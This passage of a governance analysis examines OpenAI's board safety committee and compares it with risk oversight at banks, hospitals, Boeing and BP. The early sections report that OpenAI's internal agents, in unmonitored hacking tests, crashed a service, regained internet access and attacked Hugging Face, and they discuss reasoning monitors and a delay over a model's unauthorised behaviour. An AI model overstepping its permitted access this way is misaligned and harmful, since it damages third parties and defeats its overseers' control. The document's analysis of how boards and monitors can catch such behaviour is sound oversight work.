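| June 27 | Staff linked suspicious activity to a hacking test but advised that stopping it "was not required" | None |
| July 4–7 | Agents crashed an internal service. Staff repaired it and resumed the tests | None |
| July 8–13 | Agents regained internet access and attacked Hugging Face | None |
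| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | None |
| July 19–21 | OpenAI detected the agents' activity, connected it to the attack and went public | Oversight of the company's review |
| After July 21 | OpenAI tightened its security controls | Regular briefings on the controls and their effects |
| August | OpenAI paused some training, then restarted its largest run on August 28 | None |

Most of what is known about the committee's role comes from one web page. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that the committee was overseeing the review of the incident and staff were regularly briefing it on the new controls. A week later, the company added that it would go over the completed findings with the committee and the internal Safety Advisory Group.

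The later announcements contain much less about the directors. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarises the findings, does not mention the committee. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also does not mention it and presents the training pause as the company's decision. The committee may have proposed the pause, approved it or heard about it afterwards. Companies rarely describe their directors' discussions in blog posts, so the omission is not strong evidence that the committee did nothing.

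It is also unclear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. According to OpenAI's summary, the team that saw the agents' messages in May had not made their significance clear to the leaders who handled the security incident on July 5. If those leaders did not understand what was happening, they could hardly have explained it to the board, so the information most likely stopped well below the committee. The public evidence doesn't rule out that directors heard about the signs and accepted the risk, which would reflect worse on them.

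Better information in July might not have been enough. The attack took less than a week, and part-time directors could not have supervised it hour by hour. The model most responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the power to halt a release would not have helped. The committee would have needed to act earlier, using its broader authority over how OpenAI develops models.

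A director's most useful question would have been which internal tests ran without monitoring. The tests that led to the attack were unmonitored, and OpenAI later estimated that its current monitors, which read the models' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is partly hindsight, since monitoring uses computing power and no developer can monitor everything. But tests that deliberately weaken a model's safeguards to measure how well it can hack are obvious ones to monitor first.

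The Hugging Face incident led some commentators to question periodic oversight altogether. In an article quoted by Governance Intelligence, Wolfe-Pereira blamed a governance model that relies on "documentation, static settings and occasional reviews". That criticism is fair if reviews are the only safeguard, but meeting more often would not have stopped an attack that unfolded over a weekend. Stopping such an attack requires automatic alerts and staff with the authority to shut down a test, and the committee's job is to make sure beforehand that both exist.

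When one of its most severe alerts goes off, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It has also promised clearer rules on when to escalate concerns, which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a run. OpenAI does not explain in its summary when staff must tell the board's safety committee. A simple rule would require staff to tell the committee's chair whenever a model gets past a security boundary, and to get the committee's consent before resuming the same tests.

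### Has the committee ever delayed a model?

The committee has delayed releases but is not publicly known to have vetoed one, which critics have sometimes complained about. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell Fortune (2025) whether it had ever halted a release. Six months later, he testified in Musk's lawsuit that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He added that on many other occasions it had asked for more information or data before its final review, which had also caused delays. According to Not For Private Gain, he also testified that there had been no pushback.

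The best evidence that the committee has real power comes from its own chair, though he gave it under oath. The requests for more data may be more important than the two formal delays, because they suggest that directors examine the evidence before approving a release rather than simply accept management's conclusion.

The lack of pushback is harder to interpret. Executives may respect the committee, or they may know that it can overrule them. The committee may also have asked only for delays that executives could easily accept. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without knowing which models were delayed, for how long and what changed in the meantime, and Kolter did not give those details.

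Two later delays have no known connection to the committee. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. On September 28, 2026, it delayed an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported for the Associated Press that the company's researchers had raised the concerns that led to the delay. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" once the company weighed that persistence against unauthorised behaviour. If the researchers and Jain settled the matter themselves, the committee may have had little to add, and a healthy company should work that way most of the time.

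The committee also had a role in the release of Astra. TechCrunch's *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) describes the committee as having the final say on such launches. The article also notes that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents, and that OpenAI did not answer when asked for his view.

### Part-time directors and borrowed staff

The most persuasive criticism of the committee is that it has too few resources. Not For Private Gain points out that all its members are part-time and finds no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. By September 2026, the Foundation had hired people to make grants and run its operations, but it had not appointed a chief executive. Not For Private Gain doubts that a few part-time directors can handle the number and severity of recent incidents.

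OpenAI's answer, as far as it has given one, is that its safety experts work in the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. Lopatto and Field reported from the trial that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, in teams that Kolter described to the court. On this view, hiring more experts for the committee would waste scarce talent.

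Kolter and his colleagues can learn a lot from those 200 people, but the committee oversees their work, and their managers report to the chief executive. Not For Private Gain also objects that Taylor's description leaves out the nonprofit's duty to oversee safety. A few analysts would cost OpenAI almost nothing compared with a single training run. They would read the teams' results with only the committee's interests in mind, and would not need to repeat the experiments.

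Some critics also doubt the committee's independence. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and some have other business ties. The campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card* cites evidence from Musk's lawsuit that D'Angelo, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held personal stakes in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. D'Angelo was one of the committee's four members when it became independent. An investor in a supplier of computing power has some reason to want OpenAI to grow quickly, but the campaigners' account does not show that this affected a safety decision.

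The same campaigners consider Christiano's appointment a public relations move. It came just over a month after news of the attack and about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second Foundation-only director. The timing may well have helped OpenAI, but a company interested only in publicity could have chosen someone less likely to say publicly that it was not on track to make the risk acceptable. The Foundation presented his independence as an advantage, saying its governance is stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

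Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to use the annual public report the memorandum requires to disclose when and how the committee has used its powers, what staff it has and what it knew before the attack. OpenAI could also publish the number of formal delays every year, with the general reason for each, since the number was evidently safe to disclose in court. There is a reasonable case for keeping the committee's discussions private, because people speak more freely that way.

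### Committees at other developers

OpenAI is unusual in giving a specialised committee power over releases. Anthropic's Risk Reports go to the whole board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The advantage is that no director can leave safety to a colleague on a committee. However, nobody on a full board has safety as their main job, and the board has to divide its time between safety, finance, hiring and other business.

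The largest technology companies mostly assign AI oversight to board committees that already have other work. The table shows the four biggest companies' board arrangements in 2024, which may have changed since.

| Company | Where AI risk goes on the board |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release |
| Anthropic | Whole board, along with the Trust |
| Microsoft | Environmental, social and public policy committee |
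| Alphabet | Audit and compliance committee, as part of its work on major risks |
| Meta | Audit and risk oversight committee, as part of its work on major risks |
| Amazon | Existing committees. Shareholders rejected a separate AI committee |
| SpaceX | Unclear |

An audit committee usually has experienced members, regular meetings and direct access to the company's auditors, all of which would help the SSC. But it also has to oversee the accounts, legal compliance and cybersecurity of a large business, so it may spend only twenty minutes on a frontier model at the end of a meeting. A director chosen for accounting experience is also unlikely to ask how testers elicited the model's abilities.

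Under the memorandum, OpenAI's commercial company must also have an audit and risk committee made up entirely of independent directors. OpenAI will need to keep this committee's role distinct from the safety committee's, since a risk such as the theft of a model's weights threatens both the business and the public. Having two committees will be worse than having one if each assumes that the other is dealing with such a risk.

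### How large companies assign AI oversight

Boards outside the AI industry have been assigning responsibility for AI quickly, but most still know little about the technology. The figures below come from *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Latham & Watkins, and from surveys quoted in the CLS Blue Sky Blog article.

| Finding | Share | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune 100 boards that have given AI oversight to a specific committee | Nearly half | Latham & Watkins, 2026 |
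| Boards that have formally added AI governance to committee charters | 27% | NACD, 2025 |
| Boards that discuss AI at every meeting | 26% | Protiviti and BoardProspects, 2026 |
| Directors who say their board doesn't know enough about AI | Two-thirds | EY, 2025 |
| Directors who describe themselves as fluent in AI | 23% | The Conference Board, 2026 |

The first two figures do not necessarily conflict. Fortune 100 companies are the largest in the US and tend to have more elaborate boards, and a board can assign AI oversight to its audit committee without changing the committee's charter. But an unwritten assignment is weaker because it gives the committee no new right to documents, experts or time.

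Most of these companies use AI rather than build it, so their directors worry about failed investments, data leaks and biased decisions. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article advises such boards to divide AI oversight among existing committees, for example by assigning controls to the risk committee and effects on workers to the committee responsible for staff. This is sensible for a bank with a customer service chatbot, where the problems are fairly separate and each committee already understands the ones it would handle.

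At a frontier developer, the dangers are more likely to combine. An audit committee might learn that some tests run without monitoring, while a technology committee hears that the newest model is much better at hacking. Directors who knew only one of these facts could find it acceptable. In July 2026, OpenAI's staff were running an unmonitored test on a new model that was much better at hacking than earlier ones.

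## What board risk committees have achieved in other industries

OpenAI's safety committee is about two and a half years old, so there are few results to judge it by. Banks, hospitals, aircraft makers and oil companies have much longer records of overseeing risk. Firms with strong risk oversight tend to suffer less harm, but careful firms are also more likely to set up such oversight. After US law forced some banks to create risk committees, researchers found no sign that those banks became safer.

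### An index of risk oversight at banks

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) provides the best evidence in favour of powerful risk officers. It studied 72 of the largest US banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007, and used company filings to record six facts about each group every year.

| Component of the index | Average across banks and years |
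|---|---|
| Has a chief risk officer or equivalent | 81% |
| The risk officer is an executive officer | 40% |
| The risk officer is among the five best-paid executives | 21% |
| Risk officer's pay, excluding shares and options, relative to the chief executive's total pay | 31% |
| At least one independent director on the risk committee has worked in finance | 31% |
| The committee meets more often than the average bank's | 44% |

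Ellul and Yerramilli combined these measures into a single Risk Management Index using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix that captures the most variation among them, so they didn't have to decide which measures mattered most. Four of the six measures describe the risk officer's standing, so the score depends more on that officer's importance than on the committee.

They then compared the index with tail risk, which they measured as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The average fall on those days was 4.7%. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had about 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. Ellul and Yerramilli urge caution about the size of these effects because a simple comparison can't account for every difference between banks.

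A longer analysis, from 1995 to 2010, compared each bank with itself in other years. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk was 13% lower the following year. For the average bank, that would mean a fall of about 4.1% on a bad day instead of 4.7%, a useful but modest improvement.

Comparing a bank with itself over time rules out permanent differences in culture, but a bank may still grow more cautious, cut its risks and promote its risk officer all at once. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that such shifts in caution could not explain the whole result, though they concede that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

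Another finding suggests that culture matters a great deal. Banks with high tail risk during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade, and they strengthened it no more than other banks did. If banks fitted their controls to their risks, these banks should have strengthened theirs the most.

By 2008, every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer or an equivalent, so having one can't explain why some banks did so much better than others in the crisis. If the index captures a real effect, it probably comes from how much power the officer has and how competent the committee is.

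### Committees required by law

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US response to the financial crisis, required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. Regulators also required banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the committee must meet at least quarterly, fully document its decisions and review regular reports from the chief risk officer.

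Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, used the law requiring banks above a $10 billion threshold to have a risk committee as a natural experiment. From a sample of 94 banks, they compared 14 that had to create a committee with 38 that already had one. Both groups went through the same economic recovery and most of the same new regulation, so a larger fall in risk at the 14 would have suggested that the committee was the cause. Share price volatility fell in both groups, but by no more at the 14. A second comparison, between banks just above and just below the threshold, also found no significant effect.

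Chief risk officers appeared to increase risk. At banks that had to appoint one, volatility ended up higher than the comparison predicted, by about 23% of the typical level. But there were only four such banks, and the effect disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. Risk had also risen more during the crisis at banks that already had a risk officer, so it had further to fall afterwards. That alone could explain why the four banks did worse in the comparison.

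Balasubramanyan and colleagues also cite research by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks used more risky derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin attribute this to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take risks. An executive at an AI company could likewise feel freer to take risks after the company creates a safety committee.

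The committees may be useful despite the lack of any measurable benefit. Fourteen banks are too few to reveal a modest improvement, and a bank that had grown past $10 billion without a committee may have had less need for one than its peers. LeBow College of Business' *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023) mentions this second possibility. It also reports that US banks nearly doubled their use of the word "risk" in shareholder documents between 2005 and 2015, and that the new requirements did not cause the increase.

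Volatility may also be the wrong measure of whether a risk committee works. *Why do bank boards have risk committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2021) argues that a committee can work well without lowering risk, because its job is to make sure that the bank understands its risks and is paid enough for taking them. Directors who trust the bank's risk figures may reasonably let it take more risk.

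On this view, who sits on the committee should matter more than whether one exists, and some evidence supports this. Among large banks that set up a committee voluntarily before 2010, those with more risk expertise on it had fewer bad loans and better returns for the risk they took. The share of bad loans averaged around 0.5%, and was about 0.25 percentage points lower when half the committee's members were experts than when none were. At banks that created committees after the law passed, expertise had no such association. This evidence is suggestive at best, because careful banks may be more likely to recruit experts.

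### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had a risk committee and a chief risk officer, and it still collapsed in March 2023. It had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 by taking large deposits from technology companies. It put most of the money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9. The bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day, and regulators closed it.

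The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, found in a review published that year that managers had not given the full board adequate information about risk and that the board had not held them to account. Managers' updates to directors did not properly highlight the shortage of ready cash until November 2022, four months before the bank failed. One director told supervisors that controls always lag growth.

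Executives also manipulated the bank's risk measurements. The bank had breached its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, it dealt with a breach by changing its assumptions about how long customers would keep their money in the bank. After repeatedly failing its stress tests, which simulate a crisis, it switched to less conservative assumptions in those too. These changes made the risk harder to see in the figures without reducing it. An AI developer could similarly obscure risk by redefining a capability threshold that its latest model had crossed.

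Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, supervisors and the bank had agreed that the previous officer lacked the experience for such a large institution. She stopped doing the job in April but stayed with the company until October, according to a bank filing reported by Insurance Journal (2023). A committee of senior risk officers, many of them new, ran the function until a replacement took over in December.

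The vacancy in the chief risk officer post was probably more a symptom of Silicon Valley Bank's problems than a cause. The bank had made its most damaging investments while the post was filled, and replacing an underqualified officer was sensible. A more serious problem was the officer's dependence on the chief executive. In documents quoted in Treliant's *Silicon Valley Bank Review*, supervisors criticised the board's risk and audit committees for relying heavily on the chief executive to assess the performance of the chief risk officer and the head of audit. Executive pay was tied to short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk.

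The risk committee also met often. According to the bank's proxy statement, it held 18 meetings in 2022, up from seven the year before.

The supervisors had found weaknesses in the bank's risk management as early as 2018 but kept rating its management as satisfactory, partly because profits were strong and nothing had yet gone wrong. AI directors could easily repeat this mistake too. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

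### Hospital boards and patients

Hospitals are a better test than banks of whether oversight protects people, because hospitals can count deaths. Many hospital boards paid little attention to the quality of care when Jha and Epstein surveyed 722 board chairs at US hospitals in 2007 and 2008. *Quality of care low on hospital boards' priority list* (O'Reilly, 2009) reports that only 44% counted quality among their two main criteria for judging the chief executive. Fewer than two-thirds of boards discussed clinical quality at every meeting, and most gave it less than a fifth of their time.

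*Hospital governance and the quality of care* (Jha and Epstein, 2010) found large differences between what boards did at high-performing and low-performing hospitals. James Reinertsen, a former hospital chief executive, suggested to O'Reilly that boards neglect quality because they assume it is "already pretty good or OK". Jha gave a different reason in *Quality in the board room—not just the operating room—can save lives* (2015), a column republished by The Incidental Economist. He wrote that many directors are community leaders who joined to help raise money and don't see it as their job to hold managers accountable.

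A survey of 490 US hospitals by Jiang and colleagues (2009) linked specific board practices to outcomes. The figures below come from a systematic review, *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety*. The care score measures how well hospitals followed recommended treatment, and the mortality score is a composite adjusted for how ill the patients were.

| Board practice | Care score, with and without | Mortality score, with and without |
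|---|---|---|
| Quality is a specific item at board meetings | 83.2% and 78.5% | 6.5 and 8.6 |
| Board has a quality committee | 83.8% and 80.2% | 6.2 and 7.9 |
| Executives' evaluations depend partly on quality and safety | 83.1% and 80.4% | 6.6 and 7.6 |
| Board hears of corrective action after harm to patients | 82.5% and 81.8% | 7.0 and 6.6 |

The first three differences are statistically significant and the last isn't. A standing agenda item was associated with the largest gap in mortality, which is the most encouraging result in this literature for regular reviews. However, a well-run hospital will probably have both the agenda item and good doctors, so the survey can't show that adding the item would reduce mortality. The last row shows how hard such comparisons can be to interpret, since boards may hear about more corrective action simply because more has gone wrong.

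*Hospital Board and Management Practices are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance* (Tsai, Jha and colleagues, 2015) surveyed hospitals in the US and England and found that boards that paid more attention to clinical quality had managers who monitored it better. Hospitals with better management in turn provided better care. Relias Media reports that hospitals whose boards scored above the median had an average management score of 2.98, compared with 2.70 for the rest, and that a one-standard-deviation rise in the board score went with a 0.297 rise in the management score. If 0.297 is a simple correlation, differences between boards account for about 9% of the variation in management.

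Most of the research linking hospital boards to quality of care shows only an association. This includes the study behind Relias Media's claim that the influence of boards on quality had been "proven and quantified". *Hospital Board Oversight of Quality and Patient Safety* reviewed 122 papers and found that many were surveys taken at a single point in time. *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality*, a study of eight Australian hospitals, describes the link in earlier research as generally small but significant. The randomised studies of executives' visits to wards come closer to testing cause and effect, and their results were much less encouraging.

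### Boeing before the crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 157. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

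The most detailed account of what Boeing's directors knew comes from a 2021 opinion of the Delaware Court of Chancery in a shareholder lawsuit. The court was deciding whether the case could go ahead, so it accepted the shareholders' plausible allegations as true, and the parties settled before trial. But the shareholders had obtained internal board documents, so their allegations were better founded than those in most complaints.

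According to the court, no board committee was responsible for the safety of Boeing's aircraft. The audit committee oversaw risk but focused on financial matters, and safety was not a regular item on the full board's agenda. Management reported to directors on the MAX's production schedule, costs and sales, but mentioned safety only when it chose to, and mostly favourably. Staff could raise concerns with internal safety groups, but these reported to managers and had no route to the board. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, also chaired the board.

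Boeing's board first discussed the Lion Air crash more than three weeks after it happened, on an optional call. Muilenburg, the chief executive, assured the directors that the MAX was safe. In February 2019, weeks before the second crash, they considered an internal investigation and decided to put it off. Ed Pierson, a former factory manager, wrote to the board that same month about exhausted workers and rushed production, according to a later US House investigation.

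The directors could have had much better information. In December 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. A board that routinely asked for such estimates would have had a strong reason to ground the aircraft, or at least to ask why it was still flying.

### The safety committee and the door plug

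Boeing's board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019, chaired by a retired admiral, Edmund Giambastiani. The company set up a safety organisation whose head reported to both the committee and the chief engineer. Engineers across the company would report to the chief engineer instead of to the executives responsible for building and selling each aircraft. These reforms went further than anything most AI developers have published.

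On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX a few minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to allow a repair and closed it without putting the bolts back. Nobody had recorded the removal, so no inspector knew to check.

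The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, concluded in 2025 that Boeing had failed to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also found that the company had known for about ten years of problems with its procedure for removing parts. The public record doesn't show whether the board's Aerospace Safety Committee knew about these problems.

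In February 2024, an expert panel set up by Congress reported on Boeing's safety culture. Drawing on more than 250 interviews, it described a disconnect between senior management and other employees on safety. Many staff were confused about how to report concerns, and some feared retaliation. The panel had done most of its work before the door plug failed, so hindsight can't explain its findings. More than four years on, the reforms had changed Boeing's organisational structure but had not taken hold throughout the factory.

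Nobody knows how many faults Boeing would have missed without the committee, so we can't conclude that it achieved nothing. But its first reforms dealt mainly with engineering and design, which had failed in 2018. The door plug failure came from manufacturing, and was closer to what Pierson had warned the board about.

### BP between two disasters

BP's history casts more doubt on the value of board committees, because its board received specific advice and acted on much of it. In March 2005, an explosion at the company's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. In January 2007, an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported on BP's five US refineries.

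The panel distinguished personal safety (preventing everyday injuries such as falls) from process safety (preventing leaks, fires and explosions). BP had taken its improving injury rate as a sign that its refineries were safe. The panel found that the board had not made sure management was running an effective process safety system. The panel recommended better indicators and an independent monitor who would report to the directors for at least five years.

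BP appointed an outside expert from the panel as the monitor, and he reported directly to the board's safety committee. The chief executive, Tony Hayward, had also promised to focus on safety. The monitor and the committee were in place when the Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

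The monitor could hardly have prevented the spill, because his job covered refineries, not drilling. In 2011, the national commission that investigated the spill traced it to a series of poor decisions by BP and its contractors, many of which saved time on a well that was behind schedule. The crew also misread a pressure test that should have shown them that the well wasn't sealed. No one had established a clear procedure for the test or required the crew to consult an expert about a puzzling result.

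BP and Boeing each designed their new oversight around the previous accident, and the next one happened in a different part of the business. The Baker panel's warning about misleading injury figures applied equally to offshore rigs, but because it was about refineries, BP's drilling business could easily dismiss it as irrelevant to its own work.

### Reporting lines, expertise, pay and schedules

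Some statistical evidence supports having the chief risk officer report directly to the board. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite a study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid in which banks with this arrangement had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, while having a risk committee made no difference. The arrangement is weaker, however, if the chief executive still judges the officer's work, as at Silicon Valley Bank. The committee should set the officer's pay and decide on any dismissal.

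Expertise is another recurring factor, but it has to match the danger. In Ellul and Yerramilli's sample of financial companies, risk committees had no independent director with finance experience about 70% of the time. An admiral who commanded submarines understands dangerous technology better than most directors, but may know little about how a factory records missing bolts. At an AI developer, a director who can question a hacking test may not know how the company secures its data centres.

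Bad news was available inside all three companies, but it reached the board too late or not at all. Bank risk committee chairs interviewed for research by Stulz and colleagues put great weight on being able to phone the chief risk officer without going through the chief executive. This is easy and sensible, but it helps only if the officer knows the bad news. A risk officer at Boeing's headquarters would have needed someone on the factory floor to report that workers were removing parts without recording it.

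The companies changed executives' pay only after a disaster. BP based bonuses for the last three months of 2010 entirely on safety. Boeing made safety and quality count for 60% of the annual bonus score in its airliner division from 2024. Hospitals that linked executives' evaluations to quality had lower mortality in Jiang's survey, which gives some support to tying pay to safety. The approach depends on a reliable measure, and it can fail when a company rewards the wrong one, as BP did with its injury rate.

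A committee needs power over schedules most when a delay would be expensive. After a door plug failed on a 737 MAX, the FAA, not Boeing's board, capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. BP gave a new safety division the power to intervene in its operations only after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. OpenAI's committee is ahead of both companies in that it can halt a release.

### What AI boards can and can't borrow

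Boards of AI developers can adopt these arrangements, but the evidence behind them is harder to apply to AI. Ellul and Yerramilli could relate risk management to thousands of daily share prices, and hospital researchers could count deaths. The FAA could estimate future MAX crashes because it knew a good deal about how aircraft and pilots fail. Nobody has comparable data on catastrophes caused by AI, and there are too few frontier developers for a statistical study of their boards.

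A clean record can be poor evidence of safety. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were reassured by the absence of losses, and BP was reassured by its falling injury rate. Directors of AI companies should study near misses and also deliberate attempts to defeat the company's safeguards, which can reveal a weakness before it kills anyone.

Delays in fixing weak oversight are more dangerous in AI because the technology advances so quickly. If the trend METR reported continues, AI time horizons would grow nearly fivefold during a chief risk officer vacancy as long as Silicon Valley Bank's. A developer should have a qualified deputy ready to take over the same day the post becomes vacant. If controls fall behind growth, it should also delay the next training run until they catch up.

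The disappointing results from the Dodd-Frank committees may apply less to AI. A bank's risk committee mainly serves shareholders, who often want more risk if the expected returns are high enough. OpenAI's directors have agreed to consider only the company's mission when deciding safety issues, which gives their committee a clearer reason to reduce risk. But the committee chairs in the interviews also said that regulatory matters took up a little over half of their meetings. As AI laws multiply, a safety committee could spend most of its time on compliance and have little for dangers that no law yet covers.

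The Boeing and BP cases suggest one way a board could use its time. Since the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI has rightly concentrated on monitoring its internal agents and tests. Every quarter, its directors could ask for a list of the company's other activities that could cause comparable harm, with the date when someone outside the responsible team last examined each one. The directors should look first at the activities without a date.

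## Who can appoint and remove the board

A director who keeps asking awkward questions can lose their seat. Suppose a five-member safety committee votes 3–2 to halt a release. Anyone who can replace one of the three can reverse the decision a week later without amending the committee's charter. Replacing a director may not even be necessary, since directors who know they can be replaced may not vote for the halt in the first place.

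OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) shares this weakness because its members come from the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI must tell California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but replacing a troublesome member would arguably not count as such a change.

### Five days in November 2023

On paper, OpenAI's board in November 2023 was almost entirely independent of investors. It governed a nonprofit that controlled the commercial business, its directors chose their own successors, and investors had no vote. Three of its six members worked at OpenAI: chief executive Sam Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

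On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

Investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend. Talks failed on Sunday night, and the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI team. On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

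Late on Tuesday, the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

The directors were never outvoted and kept the legal power to dismiss Altman. But Microsoft could offer the staff jobs and the computing power to continue their work, so the directors risked losing almost all of the company's employees. The staff also had money at stake, because many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. That doesn't show they acted for money, since many trusted Altman and the directors had given them no evidence against him.

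### Why the directors dismissed Altman

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board and finished in March 2024. According to Stokel-Walker, the firm found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. It also concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. When Shear took the job, he had also written that the board did not dismiss Altman over any specific disagreement on safety.

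The review deserves some weight because the lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. But two of the three directors who received it had joined the board through the settlement, and OpenAI published only a summary.

Toner has described the same events differently. In a 2024 podcast interview, she said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. Directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't oversee safety, even if no particular model worries them. The review's finding is therefore compatible with a serious safety problem, though it doesn't show that there was one.

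A less flattering reading is that the directors may have had good grounds but handled Altman's dismissal badly. They had not prepared the staff or the investors, and their first interim chief executive, Mira Murati, soon supported his return. This reading seems right but incomplete. A board that might dismiss a chief executive should have its own lawyers, a willing successor and evidence it can show to employees. But it is impossible to know whether better preparation would have saved OpenAI's directors, because Microsoft's offer would still have been open.

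### What the OpenAI Foundation controls

OpenAI kept the principle of nonprofit control when it restructured in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the commercial company but can appoint and remove all its directors, according to Stokel-Walker. Other investors therefore can't take over the board by buying more shares.

The Foundation's directors still choose their successors, as most American nonprofit boards do. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce the law against the Foundation but do not choose its board.

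The 26% stake complicates the Foundation's independence. It was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed, so a safety delay that reduced the company's value by 10% would have cost the Foundation about $13 billion in grant money. Its directors would feel pressure to avoid such a loss even if none of them had any connection to the company.

All of the Foundation's directors except Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano also sit on the company's board. If the company's directors ignored a serious danger, the Foundation could replace them, but most of those voting would be deciding whether to dismiss themselves. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still considers the agreement better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly making grants.

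The best argument for the overlap is that it keeps the Foundation informed. Directors who attend the company's meetings hear about launch dates, incidents and arguments as they come up. A completely separate board would depend on what the company sent it, and might learn of a launch from social media, as Toner says OpenAI's board did with ChatGPT.

Foundation directors do not need a vote on the company's board to stay informed. Christiano and Kolter can already follow the company's board meetings without one. If that works for them, it would work for others. OpenAI could give most of the Foundation's seats to people with no seat on the company's board and let them all observe its meetings. The company would lose nothing it needs, though finding these people would take some effort.

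The agreement may also change. If the structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, one expert quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. OpenAI may never ask, and the attorneys general, who are elected and own no shares in OpenAI, could refuse.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its structure as a listed company, which divides control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The table also draws on Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

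| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the single share | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The LTBT, which holds the single share | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
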